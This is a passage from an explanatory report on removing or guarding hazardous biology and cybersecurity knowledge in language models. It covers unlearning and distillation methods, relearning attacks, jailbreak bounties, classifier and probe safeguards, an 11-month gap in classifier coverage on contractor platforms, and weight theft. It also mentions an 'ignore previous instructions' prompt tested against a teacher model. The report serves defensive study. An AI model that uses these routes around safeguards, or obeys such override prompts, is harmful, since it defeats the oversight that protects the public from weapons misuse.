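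*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops the rehearsal idea further. MUDMAN regularly copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then computes the weight changes that would make the copy forget and applies them to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of a model that hold the knowledge, after which training can no longer locate them. Those parts are active again in the copy, so training can continue to erase them.

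MUDMAN also changes a weight only when the change would help with the retain set too, and it rescales the changes so that unlearning doesn't slow down over time. The researchers reported a 40 percent advantage over TAR, most of which came from restricting which weights to change. But they tested MUDMAN only on models with up to a billion weights, and compared it with a version of TAR without its opening stage.

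How Sondej and colleagues chose their settings matters more. In each search, they ran hundreds of trials, ended each trial with the same relearning attack, and looked for the unlearning settings that best resisted it. This gives the defender hundreds of chances to adapt to one known attack, whereas a real attacker acts after the defense is fixed. They didn't run Deeb and Roger's test, though they recommend it for settling whether their method removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

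Researchers have run that test on two later methods. Guo and colleagues' method, KUnBR, finds the groups of layers that seem to hold the most hazardous knowledge and transplants them, one group at a time, into an untouched copy of the original model. It then unlearns each group there, so that no altered layer can mask the knowledge that remains. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the most variable directions out of the objective, so that training has to change the model along other directions, where changes are harder to reverse. MCU works best when added to two earlier techniques, one of which Sondej and Yang developed after MUDMAN.

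The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that models with 8 billion weights answered correctly. The last column shows the score after fine-tuning on the other facts.

| Method | Tested by | Questions | Original | Unlearned | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Guo and colleagues | Biology and cybersecurity | 65.6 | 29.9 | 64.9 |
| KUnBR | Guo and colleagues | Biology and cybersecurity | 65.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
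| RMU | Xiao and colleagues | Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MCU, combined | Xiao and colleagues | Biology | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| RMU | Xiao and colleagues | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MCU, combined | Xiao and colleagues | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

KUnBR clearly improves on RMU but still lets some knowledge return. On a second model, Zephyr, its score rose from 23.6 to 42.7 percent. MCU's biology result is much stronger. After the attack, the model still scored close to chance, and its MMLU score had fallen only from 65.1 to 64.5 percent. RMU had cut that score to 45.5 percent in the same experiment, so the RMU model's incomplete recovery there may partly reflect general damage. MCU also helped on two other models of similar size.

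This is good evidence that unlearning can do more than hide knowledge from a brief attack, but it doesn't show that MCU is as robust as filtering. The attack used only the other four-fifths of a small set of facts, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were attacked with 305 million tokens of well-chosen papers. By Xiao and colleagues' own rule, a longer attack recovers more knowledge, although they argue that some of the changes would resist even a very long one. They have not tested MCU against jailbreaks, or against quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and sometimes revives unlearned knowledge. The cybersecurity questions test knowledge of tools and techniques, not skill at finding flaws.

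### How a good score can mislead

The score straight after unlearning is the easiest result to obtain and one of the least useful. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 20.3 percent on the biology questions after unlearning with the two most variable directions left out of the objective, and 22.8 percent with eight left out. After the attack, the first version scored 36.7 percent and the second 26.4 percent, so a developer going by the earlier scores would have chosen the version that recovered more of the capability. Another variant started at 16.6 percent, which is far enough below guessing to be a warning in itself, and rose to 35.4 percent after the attack.

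To check whether the knowledge has gone, a developer should set aside some questions before unlearning begins, then fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated facts from the same subject and test it on those questions. Testers need to be free to vary the learning rate, to train either all the weights or a small added set, and to report their best result rather than an average. They should give the same fine-tuning to the original model and, if a small filtered model is available, to one that never learned the subject. Without that last comparison, it is hard to say how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it.

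Small differences in score shouldn't decide the matter. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their own scores at up to about 5.5 percentage points, more than the 3.6-point rise in MCU's biology score. A longer attack with real papers should follow, along with practical tasks, because the separated-facts test doesn't work for skills such as programming, which is hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another. Deeb and Roger also warn that a method could pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, so even a good result doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

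The developer then has to repeat these tests whenever the model changes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by removing virology knowledge and then restoring it with another round of post-training meant to make the model more polite. It is safer to do unlearning last and to test the exact version that customers will get, after any quantization.

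*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of evidence that information has been removed. One is that the removal persists through later updates. Another is completeness, which means that the tests cover every place where the information could remain, including any document library the model can search.

### Where unlearning is still useful

Most of these failures require someone to change the weights, which ordinary users of a company's own service can't do. For those users, an unlearned model is less helpful with the hazardous subject, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers will often produce a poor answer. However, Deeb and Roger cite work in which people used carefully written prompts to recover hazardous information from an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks. Still, an attacker would have to get past both the classifiers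 and the unlearning in the same conversation, which is harder than defeating either alone.

The other advantage of unlearning is speed. A company can put an unlearned model behind its classifiers while it investigates further or trains a replacement, and it can keep the original for approved biologists who need the knowledge that unlearning damages. The original is still as dangerous as before, so the company has to protect its weights just as carefully.

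A company that sells fine-tuning should be more cautious, because training on a customer's harmless examples may restore what the company removed. It would have to test each fine-tuned model for knowledge of the hazardous subject, or offer fine-tuning only on a model that never learned it.

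## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh copy

Unlearning usually leaves the targeted knowledge somewhere in the weights, so a developer can try training a new model to imitate the unlearned one, then discarding the old weights. The new model copies the unlearned model's behaviour on ordinary text, but mostly fails to pick up knowledge that no longer affects that model's output. This can cost about as much as retraining on filtered data, though the developer doesn't have to find every hazardous document.

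### Copying only what the teacher shows

The second model, or "student", learns by distillation from the first, its "teacher". Instead of being trained only on the token that actually came next in a text, it learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

Loss = average over tokens of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the maximum entropy objective also uses. Lee and colleagues call their basic method Unlearn-and-Distill. They applied gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to a trained model, then took a student of the same design with random starting weights and trained it to match the unlearned model's predictions on the full original training corpus.

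The student sees the unwanted text again during distillation, but the teacher's predictions on that text carry almost no information. When Lee and colleagues applied maximum entropy to their bilingual model, its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38. Assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 256,000 would give a loss of 12.45, so the student learned little from Korean text except that almost any token could come next. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

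The researchers then put the models through the same relearning attack on Korean as in their oracle experiment. With all three objectives, the students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The attack used about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' longest test, but a larger share of the original training (0.4 percent compared with 0.06 percent).

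The arithmetic experiment, with models of 300 million weights, shows how much the result depends on the teacher. After unlearning with maximum entropy, the teacher solved 80 percent of the addition and subtraction problems, which it was meant to keep solving, but only 1.3 percent of the multiplication and division problems, which it was meant to forget. After RMU, the figures were 62 percent and 6.8 percent. The RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher, but not nearly as well as the filtered model.

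### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Random starting weights throw away everything the original run learned, including all the harmless parts. Lee and colleagues' second method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), keeps some of it. After unlearning, the developer makes a damaged copy of the model and uses it as the student:

Student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

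N is a set of random numbers like those developers use to start a new model. The mixing setting, α, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of each old weight is removed. The noise setting, β, controls the size of the random numbers added in its place. With α at 0, the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with both settings at 1, it is an entirely new one.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and its random number is 0.20. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, since the noise adds only 0.012. In the experiments, too, α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work.

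The developer then repairs the student by distilling from the undamaged teacher. Lee and colleagues stopped when the student reached 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the subject it was meant to keep, or after one pass through the training data. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Higher values did more damage, which took longer to repair but made the removed capability harder to relearn. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55 before the benefit was meaningful. A developer would therefore have to find a suitable α for each model and hazard, running a relearning test every time.

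At an α of 0.6, the repair used about 35 percent of the training corpus in the language experiment and 20 percent in the arithmetic one. After 500 steps of relearning, these students had regained less of the unlearned ability than models protected by RepNoise or sharpness-aware minimisation that performed equally well on the retained subject.

In a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers argues that a capability isn't stored in a separate part of a network, so removing it robustly means rebuilding much of the structure that also supports other abilities. On this view, heavy damage is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, and robust unlearning that takes little compute is probably impossible. Xiao and colleagues' biology results are some evidence against this, though the attack they tested was limited.

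### What 60 to 80 percent of the compute means

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO at its strongest setting is as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, uses 60 to 80 percent as much compute, and needs labels for only 0.01 percent of the data. But they counted compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary training step because the teacher also has to process the text.

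Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the total when the teacher already exists:

FLOP ≈ 3 × F(student) × tokens + F(teacher) × tokens

F is the work of running a model on one token without adjusting its weights, called a forward pass. It takes about two operations per weight and ordinary training takes about six, so distillation from a teacher of the same size takes eight. This changes the headline figures:

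60 percent × 8 ÷ 6 = 80 percent

80 percent × 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 107 percent

These corrected figures combine Lee and colleagues' step counts with Busbridge and colleagues' formula; Lee and colleagues don't report them. For the $1.1 billion run priced earlier, distillation would cost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Storing the teacher's predictions helps only if the developer trains several students on the same text, because the teacher has to make them once anyway.

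The correction also assumes that every step contains the same amount of text. This holds for arithmetic, where the appendix lists 360 sequences per step for both pretraining and distillation. For language, it lists 400 sequences per step for pretraining and only 240 for distillation. If the sequences were about equally long, the corrected range for language would be 48 to 64 percent. UNDO may therefore save compute, but the saving is too uncertain to be the only reason for choosing it over filtering.

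UNDO may also produce a slightly worse model. The original arithmetic model got 87.5 percent of addition and subtraction problems right, and the maximum entropy teacher used for UNDO got 79.5 percent. A student that stops at 95 percent of the teacher's performance could score as little as 75.5 percent. The main comparison measures resistance to relearning and doesn't count this loss.

The labelling figure is also less of an advantage than it looks. Judging by the batch sizes in the appendix, the Korean examples alone could have made up as much as 0.04 percent of the training tokens. That is still tiny, but filtering doesn't require people to read the whole corpus either, since a classifier like O'Brien and colleagues' can sort it with little compute.

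More usefully, a developer can test the teacher before paying to train the student. If the teacher still answers hazardous questions or has lost ordinary biology knowledge, the developer can repeat the unlearning at little cost. A developer that filters its training data instead can't check the result as cheaply.

### The weaker evidence on hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are convenient to study because they are large subjects that are easy to separate from the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, using Google's open model Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights. They set α to only 0.25 and β to 0. They then ran several attacks on each model, varying the mixture of text and question-and-answer data and the learning rate, and recorded the most successful attack for each.

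UNDO made models treated with either RMU or maximum entropy more resistant to relearning in both subjects, but it lowered their MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 percentage points. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO did not clearly outperform them as it had in the language and arithmetic experiments.

Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They didn't have Gemma's original corpus, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of other text, equal to 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion tokens in Gemma's original training. More damage was impossible to repair on that budget:

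| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Their explanation is plausible. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus at an α of 0.6 as the small models did, it would have to train on 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as it got. But nobody seems to have published a run that long, or a test of the method on a larger language model. There was also no Gemma trained on filtered data for comparison, so the claim that UNDO can match filtering rests on the two artificial tasks.

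### What can pass from teacher to student

Distilling from an unlearned teacher is a little like filtering the data with the teacher as the classifier. The teacher's predictions are close to noise on passages it detects as hazardous, but the student trains on normal predictions for everything else. A teacher that has learned to fail on direct questions may still predict the same facts correctly when they appear in another form, and the student can then learn them.

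Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found gaps of this kind in models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained two models to refuse a set of geography questions, and both refused all 159 held-out ones. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the refusing models to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model. RMU, which is an unlearning method rather than refusal training, had a similar weakness. In the models with the deepest edits, yes-or-no questions still revealed the right answer for every fact tested.

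A practical skill was also hard to remove cleanly. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of a model to remove its ability to program in Perl, the share of problems it solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent in just six training steps. Such a fast drop makes it difficult to stop before the edits damage other programming skills. Editing a single layer was easier to control, and all five runs removed a little over half of the model's Perl performance without unacceptable damage elsewhere. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in each run. That quick recovery wouldn't matter much if the model were used as a teacher, because a fresh student doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. But a teacher that can still write a good deal of working Perl would probably teach some of it to the student.

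Proud and Fram found that in some runs, saving an unlearned model with less precise numbers made the measured effect of unlearning 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller, so the teacher should be tested after it is saved.

A student may also pick up traits that never appear in its training text. In "subliminal learning", a teacher passes on a preference for some animal through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. *Bitter Lessons* argues that this happens only when teacher and student start from the same weights, which would make a fresh student safe. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions, in which preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number lists, the effect was usually much weaker between different models. But when students learned from the teacher's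 full probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the effect was not consistently stronger between models with the same origin.

This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that dangerous knowledge would pass the same way. Tang and colleagues mostly used small models, and their teachers openly expressed the preference, whereas an unlearned teacher should show as little as possible of what it knows. Liking bears is also much simpler than knowing how to grow a virus. In one version of the experiment, the effect shrank sharply when the team removed animal names from the probabilities the student learned from. Hazardous facts could pass to a student in a similar way if the teacher gives them noticeable probability when processing harmless biology text, so the developer has to run the relearning tests on the student as well as the teacher.

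*DUET* (2026) distils from a different kind of teacher, an ordinary model given an instruction before each question that makes it withhold answers about Harry Potter. A prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions largely defeated the teacher, but the distilled student resisted it better. That is useful for a company worried about jailbreaks, but a prompt is a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

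### When the extra training is worthwhile

Distilling an unlearned model makes most sense for a developer that already planned to distil its large model into a smaller one, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Unlearning first adds little expense, and the student may resist relearning far better than a model that was only unlearned. Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better small model than ordinary pretraining up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. With a larger budget, ordinary pretraining does at least as well.

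For a developer that had no such plan, a large teacher makes distillation even more expensive. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student, training takes 26 operations per token for each of the student's weights, including the teacher's forward passes. That is more than four times as much computation as ordinary training. The developer can't save money by reusing predictions stored before it discovered the danger, because those came from the model that still had the capability.

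The method may also suit a developer that can't build a reliable filter, for instance because its corpus covers many languages or the hazardous facts are scattered through ordinary documents. The developer still needs the original corpus or something close to it, which most people who download an open model don't have. It also needs a teacher in which unlearning has suppressed the dangerous ability and left the useful ones intact. If unlearning can't separate them, as seems likely for hacking, distillation will reproduce that failure at much greater expense.

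A student distilled from a pretrained model on web text also needs post-training, which, including testing, would add one or two months in the main retraining example. A developer could try to distil the finished assistant instead, but would then need large amounts of conversation and completed tasks as well as web text. Lee and colleagues' experiments also don't show how much of a modern model's skill at long tasks would survive.

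## Releasing the model behind deployment safeguards

Developers of the leading models have mostly left the weights, and the dangerous capability in them, unchanged. They instead put protections between the model and its users, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent two months later. These protections can cost little to run, and they make misuse much harder for someone who can only send the model messages. But they work only where the developer has switched them on, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them.

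### What each layer stops

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with the answers it should give. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and to give only general answers about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This stops people who ask openly, and it adds almost nothing to running costs. It's less reliable against people who know how to disguise a request, so the other layers of safeguards have to catch what it misses. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on prompts from red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. It gave safe answers to 87.9 percent of these prompts, up from 77.9 percent for the earlier o4-mini.

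Classifiers screen both the requests and the answers, and Anthropic's are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers have these examples translated, rephrased and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, then fine-tune a language model to tell the two kinds apart. To cover a new hazard, they can rewrite the rules and repeat the procedure.

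One such classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. Some answers look harmless when read without the prompt, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the two together.

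They also added a much cheaper check called a probe, which uses the main model's internal activity:

Probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers that the model's layers produce for the current token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply and add. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The probe's score is averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer. Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, and a combination of the two caught more jailbreaks than either alone.

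Account monitoring is slower but can be more thorough. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on conversations after they end, when nobody is waiting for a reply. OpenAI combines automated searches with review by biological threat experts, bans offenders, and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. Monitoring is therefore useful, because someone who gets one answer past the classifiers would have to keep doing so without being noticed.

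Even so, a developer can rarely be sure whether the use it has caught was malicious. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) describes one of the five biological cases that Anthropic disrupted. A researcher used Claude from a region where the company does not offer it, partly to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists spot a dangerous strain in nature or help somebody make one. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but said of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

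Vetting is meant to keep these safeguards from driving away legitimate scientists. Anthropic checks that an organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, then exempts it from some of the classifiers. OpenAI gives approved customers detailed answers on dual-use biology but still blocks help with weapons. A developer that grants such access depends partly on its customers' own security.

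The last layer protects the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice.

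Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It explicitly excluded state hackers who target the company and insiders who have access to systems that handle the weights.

### The classifiers before and after

Sharma and colleagues reported results from two systems. They first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

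The researchers then trained more practical classifiers covering chemical weapons and evaluated them with automated tests. The protected model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts of kinds not used in training, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation. These increases were moderate, but the practical system had not gone through the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

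Cunningham and colleagues put four designs through human red teaming and measured their costs:

| Design | Extra computation (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
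| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak is one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The last row shows the version intended for commercial use. The researchers ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anyone.

Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier less often:

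Cost per conversation = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the small exchange classifier uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10 percent of traffic, for a total of 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving relative to the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the design it replaced. The saving relative to that older design is about 29-fold. If the older design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one would add about 0.8 percent.

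The new design reduces refusals by less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but in their own tests the older design's rate was 0.073 percent. Two of the other designs had lower rates than the new one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The researchers also changed the test questions and rewards between some rounds, and the designs did not all protect the same model. The figures are good evidence that the new system needs far less compute and is no easier to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break.

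### What users and staff pay

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is only one request in 2,000, but the refusals fall mainly on biologists, doctors, students and patients, because most people never ask about viruses. Developers knowingly accept some of these refusals. *Redeploying Fable 5* says that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, because a narrower setting would let through more dangerous ones. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

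When a request triggers Fable 5's biology safeguards, the system can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these substitutions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Users had been getting the weaker model for everyday tasks such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. Anthropic evidently thought most of the substitutions were unnecessary, at least once it had better classifiers.

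OpenAI made the same compromise with ChatGPT agent, choosing to catch more dangerous answers even though this blocks some safe uses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model decides whether each answer is dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous ones, but about 35 percent of the examples it flagged were harmless.

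Safeguards also require staff. Biology experts label OpenAI's test examples by hand, and other people review suspicious accounts. At Anthropic, 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or related jobs in May 2025, just inside the 5 to 10 percent its policy called for. Someone also has to handle each appeal from a banned user. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. Those figures cover every kind of violation, and weapons research probably accounts for very few of them.

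A developer has to maintain its safeguards for as long as it offers the model, whereas most of the cost of retraining comes once. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. One method is to have a language model write many variations on a new attack and then train a classifier on them.

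### Claude Opus 4

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to be released with the usual safeguards, including refusal training. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. The company decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, partly so that it could start finding their flaws.

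That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. When Anthropic launched it in May, the company still had not established that it crossed the threshold. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, showed smaller improvements and did not come close to the threshold.

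The protections were therefore ready on launch day, about three months after Anthropic decided to prepare them. They took so little time because Anthropic had already run a jailbreak bounty in 2024 and published the research behind the classifiers in January 2025, and because the first version covered only biological weapons. A developer that discovers a danger without having done any classifier research would probably need much longer than three months.

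Since safeguards are reversible, Anthropic also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks for its user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classified as High capability for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company worried that a series of small improvements, none of them alarming alone, would push a model over it. OpenAI soon took the same precaution with another model, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

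The safeguards drew on more than a year of work. Before launch, OpenAI had 16 experienced red teamers with relevant PhDs attack early versions. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, with access to non-public details such as the monitor's reasoning. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven.

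OpenAI had working safeguards at launch only because outsiders had repeatedly broken earlier versions and there was time to repair them. OpenAI was still building the scheme for approved biologists. There was also some doubt about the security of the weights. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a review posted the following week, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard for a High model.

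OpenAI also tested whether the protected product helped novices. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one topic, the average score was 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without it. On the other, it was 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without it. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and an hour is far shorter than the weeks or months in OpenAI's account of the threat. The results are mildly reassuring about casual misuse but provide little evidence about a patient attacker.

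### How well the layers hold together

In principle, several imperfect layers can make a strong defence. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough calculation for a difficult request:

Share that gets past refusal training = 12.1 percent

Share that both classifiers catch = 96.0 percent × 83.8 percent ≈ 80.4 percent

Share that gets past everything = 12.1 percent × 19.6 percent ≈ 2.4 percent

This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each layer fails independently. A disguised request that gets past the main model may well get past a classifier too. The three figures also come from different sets of examples, some of which had already got past an earlier version of the classifier. FAR.AI, an outside group that spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, found three partial weaknesses and warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools. If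 that monitoring failed, much of the protection could fail too. FAR.AI still thought the product was more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

Bounty hunters are not the most capable attackers either, so a count of successful bounty attacks is a poor guide to what a well-funded group could do. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that used a small exchange classifier followed by a larger one, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), observes that the UK institute seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even it is close to the limit of what is possible.

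Some attacks succeed only by making the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 percent and 49 percent under two techniques for getting past classifiers. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer would be badly served by a model that makes so many mistakes. But the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

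On this evidence, safeguards suit the CB-1 threat fairly well. A person with an undergraduate science degree is unlikely to also be an expert in breaking AI systems, and would have to avoid detection for weeks. Safeguards suit CB-2 less well, because the team Anthropic imagines there has millions of dollars and could hire people to find jailbreaks, or set up a convincing laboratory and apply for access as a legitimate customer.

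### Conversations that the classifiers never checked

Red teaming tests a safeguard while it is running. In Anthropic's worst known failure, the biological classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms for 11 months, so contractors would not have needed to defeat them. The Next Web, reporting on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, puts the traffic during that gap at about 133 million exchanges, roughly 670 times the number of attempts in Cunningham and colleagues' test of their final system.

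Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red teamer. Its later search found no clear misuse, so the harm was probably small, but the length of the gap is more worrying. Logging was also off, so Anthropic's ordinary monitoring could not reveal the problem.

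The company's 2025 safeguards document had promised classifiers "consistent across environments" where partners host its models, but the contractor platforms were a different route to the models. Sharma and colleagues had found a smaller gap around their classifiers during their first bounty, when one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

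Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than defeated the classifiers themselves. Anthropic itself worries that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. A developer could look for them with fairly little effort by regularly sending a request that should be blocked through every route to the model, including internal tools and contractor platforms, and checking that it is blocked and logged. It would be sensible to do this before another thousand hours of jailbreak testing.

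### Once someone has the weights

Nearly all of these protections depend on the developer running the model, so a person who downloads or steals the weights can run it without them. Even a probe, which uses the model's internal activity, needs separate software to read its score and stop the answer, and someone running a copy has no reason to install that software.

Refusal training comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that its red-teaming standard might be "difficult or impossible" to meet if a developer released the weights, or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without supervision. The developer also can't repair mistakes in copies on other people's machines. OpenAI could patch seven universal attacks because every user reached the model through its servers.

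Deployment safeguards are therefore no remedy for a dangerous open-weight model. For a closed model, they are only as good as the security around the weights, and the security in Anthropic's 2025 plan did not extend to theft by states that target the company. A developer worried about such theft would need to remove the dangerous capability from the weights as well, or delete the model. Otherwise it must keep guarding every copy, even after it stops selling the model.

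## Delaying, restricting or shelving the model

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can delay releasing the model, limit it to chosen partners, withdraw it after launch, or abandon it permanently. The first three are easy to reverse as long as the developer controls every copy of the weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI between them used all three on leading models, in two cases because the US government intervened.

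### What stays exposed

| | Who loses access | Internal use | Theft of the weights | Training other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everyone outside, for a time | Continues | Still possible | The developer can still do it |
| Restriction to partners | The general public | Continues | Still possible | So can a partner that breaks its contract |
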